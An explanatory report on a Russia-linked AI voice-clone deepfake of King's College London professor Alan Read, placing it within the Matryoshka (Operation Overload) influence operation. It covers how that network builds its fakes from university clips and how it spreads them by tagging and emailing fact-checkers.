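# The Russia-linked deepfake of King's College London professor Alan Read

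## The fake video of Alan Read and what the BBC reported

A deepfake of Alan Read, Professor of Theatre at King's College London, came to wide notice on 27 February 2026, when BBC News published *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns*. The article was by Daria Mosolova of BBC Monitoring, the BBC department that follows media around the world. The deepfake combined genuine footage of Read, taken from a King's College London reel (a short video for social media), with an AI copy of his voice. The script likened the European Union to the Titanic and attacked French president Emmanuel Macron.

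A deepfake is video, image or audio made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. A video can therefore be a deepfake even if only its soundtrack is fake. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice, based on recordings of that person. An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert effort to sway opinion in another country.

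Mosolova wrote about two Russian networks. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, said that patterns in the Read video pointed to Matryoshka, a pro-Kremlin influence operation that has copied academics' voices since 2024. Other researchers call it Operation Overload or Storm-1679. Storm-1516 is a separate operation, despite the similar code name. It plants invented scandals through fake news sites and staged witnesses. Researchers at Clemson University in South Carolina link it to veterans of the troll factory, Yevgeny Prigozhin's St Petersburg company, whose employees posted propaganda under false identities. That link concerns Storm-1516, not the operation that NewsGuard connected to the Read video.

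Independent sources support treating Matryoshka and Storm-1516 as distinct. The AI Incident Database's *Matryoshka* page, part of a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists Matryoshka, Storm-1516 and Doppelgänger as separate campaigns aimed at Germany's February 2025 federal election. Researchers at CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, write more generally in *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence* that Russia runs several operations in parallel, with different methods and targets.

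The Read video also differs in content from typical Storm-1516 inventions. NewsGuard's *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals* gives examples, including a claim that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had secretly bought a French private bank for 1.2 billion euros. A reporter can check that made-up event with the bank, but the Read video fabricates an opinion, which Read himself is best placed to refute.

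Matryoshka and Storm-1516 are names of "information manipulation sets". The European Union's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026), uses this term for a body of tools and habits that analysts presume to come from one source. It warns against confusing the set with the state, organisation or person behind it, who may be unknown. Assigning a video to Matryoshka means that it resembles other videos in the set. Establishing who pays for the set requires further evidence.

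### The professor and the clip

Read has no obvious connection with European Union politics. According to *Professor Alan Read* (King's College London), he worked at Dartington College of Arts and a theatre workshop in London's Docklands in the 1980s, and later directed the talks programme at the Institute of Contemporary Arts. In 2006 he became the first Professor of Theatre in the college's 175-year history. His books run from *Theatre & Everyday Life* (1993) to *The Dark Theatre* (2020), and his recent work is about the overlap of legal process and performance, particularly in the public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire.

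Read's title, his well-known university and recordings of his voice could all be useful to someone making a fake. He has written essays for broadcast on BBC Radio 4 and appeared on channels as far away as Seoul, but a fake would have required very little of this material. Dominic Lees, who convenes a research network on synthetic media at the University of Reading, said as little as 15 seconds of real speech could be enough, in *Deepfake videos show BBC presenters promoting alleged Elon Musk investment project*, a check by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact. Almost any academic who has given a public lecture already has that much speech online.

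Read found out about the video because an obscure account tagged him in it. The reason for the tag is unclear. The account may have belonged to the operation, or to a stranger who had come across the clip and thought Read should know. Read was surprised, according to Prayer Alert's *Social media*, a short digest of the story by a Christian news service, which calls the speech a political rant that he had never made. The digest also says that the makers synthesised his face as well as his voice, but this is probably a loose paraphrase, since the BBC describes a voice-over on real footage.

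Other academics have had similar experiences. Around December 2024, the Russian investigative outlet The Insider examined a video in which Ronald Hutton, a historian at the University of Bristol, appeared to attack Zelensky. The video opened with part of a genuine recording about folklore and vampires that did not mention Ukraine. Hutton told the outlet that the political statements were "not my own", and his university issued a similar statement. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 909* describes a series of such videos, in which Matryoshka allegedly made academics appear to support Russia and call for Ukraine to surrender. An on-the-record denial from the speaker is the simplest evidence that such a video is fake, and Read gave his through the BBC. His King's profile does not mention the episode.

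Faking a professor's voice is not in itself a sign of Russian involvement. In August 2025 David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool, learned from a colleague's email that he was on TikTok. Full Fact's *Revealed* (2025) reports that someone had altered footage of him at a real conference so that he talked about an ailment called "thermometer leg", as part of a trade in fake academics who promote food supplements. The technique and choice of victim were close to those in the Read case, but the motive was money. The Read video differs in the political content of the speech and in the similarities that NewsGuard saw between it and earlier Matryoshka work.

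Politicians are more familiar targets of deepfakes. In another fact check, of a false Macron video, Full Fact mentioned suspected audio fakes of Keir Starmer, Wes Streeting, Sadiq Khan and Joe Biden. But reporters follow what politicians say, and a sudden outburst from one of them would draw questions within hours. Few people outside Alan Read's field know what he thinks about Macron, so most viewers have nothing to compare the clip with.

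### What is missing from the article

Mosolova does not give the date of the clip, the platform it appeared on, the account that posted it or the number of views. These omissions are understandable in a news feature about a wider trend, but they limit what anyone can conclude about this video.

Without a date, a researcher cannot place the clip among Matryoshka's other productions or say what was happening in French politics when it came out. The platform matters because each company has its own rules on synthetic media and its own record of removing it. (The word "reel" is Meta's name for short videos on Instagram and Facebook, but here it describes the college's original, and the fake could have run anywhere.)

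The missing account is perhaps the most serious gap. In the same week as the BBC article, Euronews (2026) examined a set of Matryoshka videos about Zelensky and found that at least ten accounts had shared them within two hours, with identical or nearly identical captions. Several of the accounts were new and had no earlier activity. Anyone with the links could repeat that check, but for the Read video an outsider has only NewsGuard's judgement to go on. The published facts also don't show whether the clip reached a large audience or hardly anyone besides Read.

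More details are sometimes available about an operation like this, as a case from earlier that month shows. On 4 February 2026, a site posing as the French outlet France-Soir ran an article accusing Macron of ties to Jeffrey Epstein, under the name of a Le Parisien journalist who had written none of it. Deschamps (2026), in *La désinformation assistée par IA ?*, reports that Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, attributed the operation to Storm-1516 "with very high confidence", and that posts on X by accounts that were very probably paid brought the story about 1.1 million views. For the Read video, there is an attribution but no date, platform, audience figure or stated degree of confidence. The figures for the fake France-Soir story can't be used in place of the missing ones, because that story belongs to the other network.

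### Why France and the European Union

The BBC article appeared in the first week of the fifth year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began on 24 February 2022. Ukraine's defence depends heavily on money and weapons from European governments that have to face voters. Macron is among the chief organisers of that support. The UK government's *Co-chair's statement of the Coalition of the Willing* (2026) records that he co-chaired the 24 August 2026 meeting of the coalition, a group of states backing Ukraine, with the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, and Zelensky. A speech that mocks Macron and depicts the European Union as a doomed ship therefore attacks a leading backer of Ukraine and the bloc to which most of Ukraine's European supporters belong.

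EEAS analysts detected 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation worldwide in 2025. France was the second most frequent target after Ukraine, ahead of Moldova and Germany. The analysts attributed 29 per cent of the incidents to Russia and 6 per cent to China, and did not attribute the rest to a named state. The EEAS describes its data as a selective sample, shaped by the languages and regions it monitors, so France's rank applies only to detected cases.

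One in four incidents involved AI tools, either to make the content or to distribute it. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, writes in the foreword that AI-generated videos and images "have become the new norm", a considerably stronger claim than that figure supports. Still, a quarter of the total is about 135 incidents in a year, and a single doctored reel of a theatre professor is minor by comparison.

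Fakes about French leaders predate the recent surge. In February 2024, a doctored French television report falsely claimed that Macron had cancelled a trip to Ukraine because of a Ukrainian plot to kill him. The broadcaster confirmed that it was made with AI, according to a fact-check in the AI Incident Database. As in the Read video, the makers attributed false claims to a trusted source.

Pressure on France has continued since the BBC article. By August 2026 French authorities had detected false stories about two politicians eyeing the 2027 presidential election, Edouard Philippe and the Kremlin critic Raphaël Glucksmann. The Straits Times' *France suspects meddling by Russia in run-up to presidential polls, says source* (2026) lists forged documents and AI voices among the methods and names Storm-1516 as the network responsible. On 4 December the British and French governments jointly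 condemned the promotion of a purported transcript of a call between Macron and Burnham as "a new low for the Kremlin", according to Meduza's *France and Britain say Russia's fake transcript of a call* (2026). A day later Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, told a conference in Doha that Russia was escalating its operations in Europe, according to The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026).

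Anonymous clips may give Russia an advantage that its own broadcasters lack. Western governments sanctioned RT and Sputnik, its two main outlets for foreign audiences, soon after the invasion. Sophie Williams-Dunning of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, told the BBC that covert campaigns offer a "plausible deniability that complicates counter-influence efforts", a remark that RUSI (2026) reproduces on its site. Before a government can impose sanctions over a video from an unknown account, it must establish who is behind it.

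### Who does the tracking

A handful of organisations do much of that work, and they differ in what they can observe and whom they answer to. NewsGuard is a business that sells reliability ratings and data on false claims to clients including advertisers and AI companies. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian imitation of Western news outlets rose by 850 per cent in a year. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) is a London-based think tank that studies online extremism and disinformation.

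Clemson's Media Forensics Hub is a university research centre that investigates deceptive activity on social media. Darren Linvill, one of its leading researchers, was already commenting on Russian networks of fake news sites when the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2024) looked into one of them. Viginum, a French government agency, became known abroad in February 2024 for its report on a Russian network of at least 193 propaganda sites, which it called Portal Kombat. As part of the government, it can attribute an operation with an authority that a company or university lacks, but it also serves the state whose president is often the target.

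## How real footage and a cloned voice were combined

Matryoshka's videos of academics follow a common format. They open with a few seconds of real footage in which an academic faces the camera, gives their name and often mentions a university. The picture then cuts to stock footage, news photographs or a portrait of a politician. After the cut, a clone of the academic's voice reads a script the academic has never seen, so the same person seems to be still speaking. The Insider's *Fake AI versions of world-renowned academics are spreading claims*, from December 2024, gives the earliest detailed description. The outlet worked with Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Kremlin bots and posts on X as @antibot4navalny. Together they matched the openings to real recordings and concluded that AI had produced the speech that followed.

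AFP's *Pro-Russian disinformation makes its Bluesky debut* (2025) covers dozens of videos posted on the social network Bluesky, all with the same staging and each with a university's name or logo. In one, a law professor at Aix-Marseille University appears to complain of "numerous errors" in the organisation of the Olympic Games and to connect them with France's economic difficulties. In the original, which AFP found on the university's Instagram account, the professor reviews the department's year and never mentions the economy. Part of the fake's message was in its caption, which blamed sanctions against Russia.

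*A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, Gilbert's article in the technology magazine WIRED, describes another case. Isabelle Bourdon, a senior lecturer at the University of Montpellier, had talked on the university's YouTube channel about winning a social science prize. In February 2025, a video on X combined that footage with a cloned voice, so that she seemed to urge Germans to riot and to vote for the far-right party Alternative for Germany.

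In all these cases the source material was a university's own publicity, as with the King's College London reel of Read. Such clips suit the purpose well because they are short and public, usually have clean sound, and often begin with the speaker saying who they are.

### Ronald Hutton and the vampire

Ronald Hutton's case is among the best documented. His genuine talk was about vampires, and the makers of the fake kept that subject. After the opening, the picture changes to a portrait of Ukrainian President Zelensky, while the cloned voice calls him a vampire who feeds on the lives of the citizens he sends to war.

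The false speech in the Bourdon video is unrelated to the real speech, but the Hutton script connects the two. A viewer who has just heard a historian talk about folklore may therefore take the vampire for a scholar's metaphor. The script's writer had probably watched the recording, or at least knew what it was about, which is more care than one might expect from an operation that produces fakes in bulk.

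The University of Bristol analysed the video at The Insider's request and verified the use of AI. The Insider does not describe the university's method, but the original recording and Hutton's denial are almost enough on their own to support the finding. The makers needed AI only for the sound after the cut, because a genuine clip and a portrait were enough for the pictures.

### Why the picture cuts away

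To make a filmed person seem to say new words, a faker has to change the mouth in every frame. The lips must close on a "p" or a "b" at the right moment, the jaw and cheeks must move with them, and the new pixels must match the light and the angle of the head. Video commonly runs at 25 or 30 frames a second, so faking a forty-second speech requires changing at least a thousand frames. Viewers tend to notice small errors in how a mouth looks or moves.

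If the speaker is off screen, viewers can't compare lips with sound, and ordinary editing software can lay any soundtrack over any pictures. Only the switch from the real voice to the clone is delicate, and even that is helped by viewers being used to hearing an interviewee over other images on television. To change the message or translate it into another language, the makers need new audio and perhaps a few different photographs, but they can keep the opening as it is.

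Still, quite small operators can alter faces. Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* (2025) includes several fakes, among them one of the Liverpool doctor David Taylor-Robinson, in which somebody had altered the footage itself so that the speaker seemed to deliver the sales pitch on camera. The quality varied. Duncan Selbie, a former chief executive of Public Health England, called the fake of himself "an amazing imitation", whereas an apparent deepfake of the Russian economist Natalia Zubarevich spoke with both American and British accents. If supplement promoters can alter faces, the people behind Matryoshka presumably can too. They probably cut away because it saves work on each video and they make a great many.

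### What the BBC establishes about the Read clip

The BBC establishes that a fake voice-over was added to a genuine reel, and describes the voice as nearly identical to Read's. A still shows him speaking to the camera outdoors, beside a brick building and red railings, with the subtitle "hello, I'm Alan Read".

That still shows a self-introduction to camera, as the format would suggest. It isn't clear whether the frame comes from the college's reel or the doctored copy, and the greeting could look the same in both.

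The rest is inference, because the BBC does not mention a cut to stock footage or say how long Read stays on screen or whether anyone altered his lips. The video may have cut away from Read after the greeting and played the cloned voice over other images, as in the Hutton video. The voice may instead have played over unaltered footage of Read talking, in which case his lips would not have matched the words. It is also possible that software re-animated his mouth.

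If NewsGuard is right about the network, a cut is the most probable of these, because Matryoshka built its other videos of academics that way. The term "voice-over" also normally means speech laid over pictures. Read told the BBC that "almost everything" in the video was egregious, which would fit a fake that opened with a few real seconds, though the word "almost" is weak evidence. However, the BBC also refers to Read's "avatar", a word that people often use for an animated likeness. Comparing the reel and the fake side by side would probably settle the question.

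### How a voice clone works

Modern voice cloning usually has three stages. In the first, a program called an encoder converts a recording of the target, x, into a list of numbers, e = E(x), often a few hundred long. The list describes the voice but not the words spoken. Developers train the encoder on recordings of thousands of people until two clips of the same person give nearly the same list and clips of different people give very different lists.

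A speech model then takes a written text, t, together with that list, and works out how the text would sound in that voice. Its output, s = S(t, e), is usually a compact description of the sound, such as a chart of how much energy there is at each frequency from one moment to the next. Finally a decoder turns the description into an audible recording, y = D(s). The whole chain is

y = D(S(t, E(x))).

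Only x has to come from the person whose voice is copied. The encoder, the speech model and the decoder have already learned the patterns of human speech from other people, so a little audio is enough to specify which kind of voice to produce. The operator can use one recording for any number of scripts by changing t while keeping e the same. Some newer systems skip the separate list and give the recording directly to the speech model as an example to continue, but the principle is much the same.

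Dominic Lees's estimate, in the previous section, was that cloning a voice takes at least 15 seconds of recorded speech. Ohio University, in an article on telephone scams, puts the minimum at only a few seconds. Both figures are rules of thumb, and the result also depends on how clean the recording is and how closely the clone has to match the voice. By either estimate, a university reel of ordinary length could have supplied Read's face, his greeting and the voice sample. The BBC does not say which recording the makers used for the voice.

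In a study from October 2024, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, tested how well people can tell cloned voices from real ones. According to Indicator's summary, they cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial service and played pairs of clips to volunteers. When one clip was real and the other was its clone, the volunteers judged almost 80 per cent of the time that both came from the same person. They did so only slightly more often when both clips were real recordings of one speaker. They correctly identified synthetic clips as fake about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

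Unlike someone scrolling past the Read video, those volunteers knew that some clips might be fake and had a second recording for comparison. Cloning software may also have improved in the two years since the experiment. The experiment doesn't show how well a cloned voice would fool family or colleagues, who know a person's turns of phrase as well as the voice. Read himself objected to the content, which he called "utterly alien to me".

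### Why academics

ISD's *Stolen voices* (2025) has the best figures on whose voices Matryoshka copies. ISD's analysts reviewed 135 pieces of content that the operation posted on X between January and March 2025. About 40 per cent of the videos combined what appeared to be real footage of academics, reporters or police officers with AI-generated audio. The operation copied academics' voices roughly four times as often as those of people in other sectors.

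The sample is limited because the analysts searched for the stories and countries that Russian operations commonly favour, and X had removed some material before they could record it. ISD does not say how many of the 135 items were videos, so the 40 per cent can't be converted into a number of clips. But modest gaps in the sample would be unlikely to reverse a fourfold difference.

ISD suggests that the operation targets academics because people see them as authoritative experts but generally don't recognise them. This combination is rare. A film star has no special authority on sanctions, and a foreign minister has a familiar voice. A lecturer has a title, a university's name and a voice that most of the audience has never heard. The format artificially extends a real speech, and ISD adds that this is hard to detect when the audience doesn't know the speaker.

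Peter Benzoni, an analyst at the Alliance for Securing Democracy, gave AFP a similar explanation. He thought posing as universities might be an appeal to authority, adapted to Bluesky's users.

The speakers' expertise seems to matter little. Matryoshka's fakes show a law professor assessing the Olympics, a historian of folklore giving opinions on the war in Ukraine and, if NewsGuard is right, a theatre scholar denouncing the European Union. Perhaps the makers start from the footage and use whichever professor has recently appeared on camera. If they wanted the most persuasive speaker for each claim, they would look for economists and specialists in international relations. No researcher has shown how they choose, but the origin of the known clips fits this explanation.

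The operation seems to prefer moderately well-known people when it takes names for its accounts, as it does with voices for its videos. *Operation Overload* (Fecher, Warren and colleagues, 2026), a report from Clemson's Media Forensics Hub that is separate from the Clemson work on Storm-1516, examined Matryoshka accounts on Bluesky in January and February 2025. The network was stealing the identities of "moderately known people of influence", from political candidates to university staff, who had not yet opened accounts there.

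Famous academics are also the subject of deepfakes, but of a different kind. eNCA (2026), a South African news channel, reported on deepfakes of John Mearsheimer, an American scholar of international relations, and the economist Jeffrey Sachs. Both are well known for their opinions on foreign policy, so a faker can exploit what audiences already expect them to say. eNCA mentioned agenda-driven actors in geopolitical rivalries and anonymous scammers, but did not connect these videos with Matryoshka.

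A smaller share of the operation's later posts impersonated individuals. ISD's *Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), which covers April to June of that year, reports that posts impersonating individuals, such as journalists or academics, fell by 30 percentage points to 7 per cent of the total on X. This implies about 37 per cent in the previous quarter, a share of all posts that isn't directly comparable with the 40 per cent of videos. Over the same period, the share impersonating media organisations rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and the share in English rose from 69 to 96 per cent.

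ISD thinks the operation was probably trying to simplify and speed up production. This is plausible, because a fake professor requires a suitable clip, a voice sample and a script that can follow the real opening, while a fake news report may need little more than a broadcaster's logo on borrowed footage. Although voice cloning is cheap, it seems to have been one of Matryoshka's more laborious methods. The makers kept using it, however. The BBC placed the Read video in a wave that had spread over the months before February 2026.

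### From professors to film stars

*An old dog with no new tricks* (Maristany de las Casas, 2026), an ISD investigation of Matryoshka's campaign against German state and municipal elections, describes the same format in later videos made from celebrities' clips on Cameo, a service where well-known people sell short personal messages. On 1 September 2026, the operation opened videos with real Cameo clips of the actress Sarah Jessica Parker and the boxer Mike Tyson. The picture then switched to stock footage or still images while an AI-generated imitation of the celebrity's voice delivered the false message. The campaign urged Germans not to support Chancellor Merz's party, and Parker's clone made a degrading offer to anyone who donated 100,000 euros to it.

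Cameo clips are much like university reels. The speaker looks into the camera and addresses the viewer directly, and anyone who visits the profile can access the clip. But the operation loses the advantage of an obscure speaker, because millions of people know Tyson's voice and can hear when an imitation is poor. An American boxer also has no obvious reason to care about a vote in Saxony-Anhalt. The makers seem to have given up the professor's credibility for a better chance of attracting attention.

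They also reused material. Maristany de las Casas found that a manipulated clip from the actor James Marsters's Cameo profile first carried a hashtag against sending weapons to Zelensky, then reappeared in the German campaign with a hashtag calling for the division of Germany. A neutral opening is most useful for this kind of reuse, because a greeting that mentions neither country fits either message.

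About 40 per cent of the videos in the German campaign appeared to use AI voice-overs. This is similar to ISD's figure for early 2025, but the two percentages measure different things. The earlier figure counts real footage of people with AI audio added, while the later one also includes synthetic voices that sound like a newsreader but don't imitate a specific person. The similarity therefore doesn't show that the share of videos impersonating real people had returned to its former level.

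### Consumer tools and the question of Sora 2

None of this requires special software. CheckFirst, a Finnish company, and Reset Tech, a London-based nonprofit, studied Matryoshka's output between September 2024 and May 2025. According to CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, the operation produced nearly 600 pieces of false content in that time and used the identities of more than 180 people and institutions. The researchers had counted 230 pieces in the year to June 2024. Gilbert reports that the number of videos rose from 150 to 367. Because the later period was shorter, the monthly rate rose from roughly a dozen to more than forty. Most of the recent videos used AI in some way.

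Aleksandra Atanasova, a lead researcher at Reset Tech, told Gilbert that the operation did not appear to have custom AI tools and relied on publicly available voice and image generators. The researchers attributed the growth in output to free online consumer tools of this kind. They could identify only one with any confidence, the image generator Flux, made by the German company Black Forest Labs. An image-analysis tool gave a 99 per cent likelihood that several fake pictures, some purporting to show Muslim migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris, had come from Flux. Nobody has publicly named the software used to clone the voices.

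In January 2025, Valentin Chatelet of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told AFP that the campaign had managed to "industrialize" its production of fake voice-overs. The product most prominent in accounts of the 2026 wave was released eight months later.

The product was Sora 2, a video generator that OpenAI released on 30 September 2025. It could create a scene from a written description, and OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) advertised synchronised dialogue and sound effects. The BBC reported that Russia-linked videos increased several months after the release. It said smaller rivals then competed for customers by cutting prices or dropping safety measures, such as the watermarks on Sora 2's videos. Arman Tuganbaev, a Russian AI expert, told the BBC that OpenAI tried to block videos of specific people while "second-tier apps will give you that option".

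The sequence is suggestive, but the BBC offers no evidence that anybody used Sora 2 or one of its rivals on the Read video. The article's Polish example is a better match for such software. In late December 2025, AI-generated young women appeared on TikTok calling for Poland to leave the European Union. A video generator can invent people like that from nothing. (Poland's government blamed Russia for the clips. The BBC does not assign them to either Matryoshka or Storm-1516.)

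A voice-over like Read's doesn't require a video generator. The college had already filmed him, and the makers could have used stock footage for the rest, as they did with other academics. The Hutton video, which was made this way, came out about nine months before Sora 2. The makers would have needed AI for the picture only if they re-animated Read's lips, and a tool that alters existing film would have been enough for that.

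OpenAI shut the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026. *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, published by OpenAI, gave 24 September as the closing date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model. In October, The Information published *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. According to Yang Liang's (2026) summary of that report for the Chinese site DoNews, OpenAI was in talks to hand Sora to a start-up that would turn it into a professional tool for film-makers, but the two sides had not agreed terms. Matryoshka was still putting cloned voices over stock footage in September 2026, months after the Sora app closed.

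## How the Matryoshka network spreads its videos

Some Matryoshka accounts post the videos, and others send the links to journalists and fact-checkers and ask them to check whether the story is true. The network was already doing this in 2023, before it began copying academics' voices, and it was still tagging newsrooms in September 2026.

### Discovery and names

The first post that Viginum's *Matriochka* (2024) links to the operation is a fake Fox News report from 5 September 2023, accompanied by a message that asked various media to verify it. The practice probably began slightly earlier, because CheckFirst and its partner Reset Tech have collected similar emails from August 2023.

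Bot Blocker noticed the pattern on X and exposed it with AFP in January 2024. They described "dozens or even hundreds" of fake accounts, according to a summary by the American security company Recorded Future (2024). Bot Blocker named the network Matryoshka, the Russian word for a nesting doll. The name fits because each request to a newsroom contains another account's post, which contains the fake.

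CheckFirst and Reset Tech introduced the name Operation Overload in June 2024. They had been following the same material on Telegram and in emails to fact-checkers, and they thought a name coined for activity on X was too narrow. *Stormkiller*, a report on a related network by the American company Alethea, notes that Microsoft uses the name Storm-1679. Microsoft gives "Storm" numbers to groups it has not yet fully identified, so the similarity to the name Storm-1516 does not imply a connection.

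The three names did not originally cover exactly the same activity. In June 2024, Viginum considered it only probable that the people posting on X had also sent the emails. Researchers now generally treat the names as synonyms.

### From Telegram to X

A fake report about a goalkeeper, styled as a report from the German magazine Der Spiegel, followed the usual route from the messaging service Telegram to X. A Russian-language Telegram channel published it at 19:01 on Sunday 28 April 2024, and a Matryoshka account posted it on X at 12:30 the following Tuesday. By Viginum's timings, a false television report about the Eurovision Song Contest took about two days to reach X, and fake images of antisemitic graffiti in Paris took nearly five.

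The graffiti probably never existed. The operation's makers drew caricatures and pasted them onto photographs of real streets, mostly in France and Germany. CheckFirst found that they often combined several kinds of fake to support one story, such as a graffiti picture in an invented newspaper article about the graffiti, a practice it calls "content amalgamation". A journalist who searches for the graffiti may then find what looks like separate coverage but all comes from the same source.

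By 2025 more than 600 Telegram channels were sharing the operation's content, according to Gilbert. ISD left Telegram out of its 2025 study because the posts there often seemed to be meant for Russian speakers, so foreign newsrooms are probably not the main audience on that platform.

CheckFirst and Viginum disagree about who makes the material on Telegram. CheckFirst attributes all of it to one actor. It found that three channels had once published the same image file within a second of each other, about fifteen seconds after its first upload, which suggests that one person could post to all three. Viginum noted that three channels that often published the fakes first seemed to have different administrators and editorial lines. It suspected that outsiders supplied the fakes and perhaps paid the channels to run them. On this view, the people behind the X accounts were reusing Russian domestic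 propaganda at little cost.

The Telegram evidence is inconclusive, because a paid supplier could also have posting rights on several channels. But Viginum's explanation fits the later output less well. In 2026 the operation falsely accused regional candidates in Saxony-Anhalt of crimes, and it is hard to see why anyone would have originally made those stories for Russian viewers.

### Tagging the newsrooms

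On X, two or three accounts, which Viginum calls "seeders", usually post a fake within a few minutes of one another. Between 30 and 45 minutes later, two or three other accounts start replying to the latest posts of chosen newsrooms. Viginum calls these accounts "quoters" and CheckFirst calls them "pingers". Each reply includes a seeder's post and often a short message. The replies come on average 45 seconds apart and continue for hours. Viginum counted at least 90 such rounds between September 2023 and June 2024, each aimed at 50 to 150 people and organisations.

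CheckFirst documented a round of posting on 2 February 2024. One account posted a fake film poster about Zelensky, supposedly from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. A few hours later, a second account began replying to other users with a link to the poster. The account soon posted 128 replies, which reached more than 140 organisations, including the Bosnian fact-checkers Istinomjer.

The accounts regularly switch roles. Viginum followed one account through five rounds in two weeks of March 2024, and it acted as a seeder three times and a quoter twice. Most accounts in CheckFirst's sample stopped posting after they had served in both roles. The researchers think the rotation was meant to make detection harder for X.

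Viginum concluded that people were probably running these accounts by hand, because the accounts made mistakes that software probably wouldn't. One quoter pasted in another's text, and some replies had typos. The operators apparently worked through a fixed list of targets for each country, and on the French list they seem to have confused the magazine Le Nouvel Obs with an unrelated user called "lobs". Their list also included Bot Blocker, the project that had exposed them.

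CheckFirst counted more than 800 targeted organisations in over 75 countries, and nearly 70 per cent of the targeted accounts belonged to journalists, news outlets or fact-checkers. Viginum counted just over 500 targeted accounts. Part of the difference may be because a reply on X also tags everyone mentioned in the original post, and CheckFirst's total includes some of these accidental targets.

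This may explain the tag through which Alan Read discovered the deepfake of himself. Viginum found universities among the targets, so an operator may have tagged him or his college deliberately. If the clip ran on X, he may instead have been tagged by accident when someone replied to a post that mentioned him.

### Bought, stolen and hired accounts

Until February 2024, most of the accounts that Viginum examined seemed to come from a commercial supplier. The user names of some still included WebMasterMarket, the name of a company that sells X accounts, a few weeks before the operation used them, and their recent posts promoted cryptocurrencies. Other accounts were new, with computer-generated portraits and no followers.

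CheckFirst identified 100 accounts. At least 20 were older accounts that the operation had repurposed, and some of these had apparently been hacked. One had belonged to a teenager from Puerto Rico, who opened it in 2012 and posted in Spanish until March 2014. Nine years later, the account started sending a fake video to newsrooms, with the teenager's photograph still on the profile. In February 2024, it posted a video with the CIA's logo.

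An old account's age and ordinary posts make it look more real than a new one. A journalist who checks only the joining date would find nothing suspicious about the Puerto Rican account. The nine-year gap and the change of language and subject are better clues.

Other accounts then repost the videos. In *Chinese bot network is amplifying Russian disinformation about the US election* (2024), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that reposts of false stories about fraud in the 2024 American election came almost entirely from a bot network (many accounts under common control). The network also reposted cryptocurrency content, which suggests a service for hire more than a Chinese government campaign. In 2025, CheckFirst also referred to "hired amplification networks" on X. Such networks can raise a post's engagement figures without showing it to many people.

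### The emails and how to count them

The operation also makes this request privately by email. The senders pose as concerned citizens and generally use Gmail addresses made up of a first name, a surname and a number. The subject line might be "Please check" or "Bedbug news". The body contains a sentence or two about the story and a list of links. In the 221 emails that CheckFirst collected for its first report, 175 links led to Telegram and 53 to X. Gilbert reports that the operation did not use AI to write the emails, even after it began making most of its fakes with AI.

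The emails arrived from Monday to Friday and stopped for the main Western public holidays, including the long Ascension weekend in May 2024. Most organisations received identical emails, but one sent to the German investigative outlet CORRECTIV in February 2024 was partly in Russian. On the same day, CORRECTIV and three other organisations received the same text in English from a different address.

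The published totals range from a few hundred emails to 170,000. CheckFirst recorded "over 700" emails between September 2024 and May 2025. For the same period, Gilbert gives a figure of up to 170,000, sent to more than 240 recipients. Neither explains the difference, but 700 messages sent to 240 recipients each would make 168,000 emails. The larger figure therefore probably counts each message once for every recipient, while the smaller one counts it only once.

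If so, 170,000 is an upper limit, as the words "up to" imply, and is correct only if nearly everyone on the list received nearly every email. An earlier figure has a firmer basis. In 2024 CheckFirst obtained a dataset which showed that the operation had sent about 71,000 emails to nearly 250 organisations between January and September, an average of roughly 285 each, or three every two working days. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian organisation on the list, analysed 339 emails it had received. Its report, *AI-powered propaganda operation Overload*, says that over half of the visual material in them was altered or AI-generated.

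Even by the lowest count, someone wrote about four new emails every working day in the winter of 2024–25. Together, the recipients may have spent much more effort, because each had to decide whether to investigate.

### Why tell the fact-checkers?

Researchers have several explanations for why the Matryoshka network seeks out the people best equipped to expose it, whom a deceptive operation would normally avoid.

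CheckFirst thinks the operators want publicity, even from a debunk. A small account may have hardly any readers, but a newspaper article about the fake can reach many, and some of them will remember the claim and forget the correction. In February 2024 a CORRECTIV journalist replied to one of the emails with an assessment of the stories. The sender thanked the outlet and asked whether its work could "be seen by as many people as possible". CheckFirst treats this as an admission of the operation's purpose, but it is fairly weak evidence alone, since a genuine member of the public who had reported a fake might have asked the same thing.

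The timing of posts is better evidence for the explanation. CheckFirst charted posts about one fake and found that they peaked when fact-checkers published their debunks, then stopped. A few reappeared weeks later, possibly to prompt another round of checks. If the operators had wanted people to believe the story, they would have had reason to keep promoting it after a debunk. CheckFirst found more than 250 fact-checks and articles that mentioned the fakes, and judged that the operation had achieved its goals in its first months.

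The name Overload refers to a second possible aim, wasting fact-checkers' time. Janina Lückoff, who leads the fact-checking team at the German broadcaster BR24, told The New Arab that dealing with fake media content "ties up our capacity". Her team considers what a claim's makers might want before deciding whether to check it. When an account asked BR24 about one clip, the broadcaster showed the clip's links to pro-Russian disinformation accounts.

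This approach seems to have reduced the burden. Fact-checkers in Southeast Europe were still receiving the emails about a year and a half after the operation began, but SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* reports that the emails affected their work much less because they had learned to recognise them. The operators kept sending the emails anyway, which suggests that overload was not their only aim, or that nobody was measuring whether it worked.

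Viginum gave most weight to a third aim, damaging the reputation of fact-checkers and Western media. It judged that reaching an audience was secondary, partly because so few people saw the posts. Some outlets that responded to the requests then received many more. The use of media logos also fits the third aim, because viewers who learn that a "BBC" video was false may become less willing to believe a real one.

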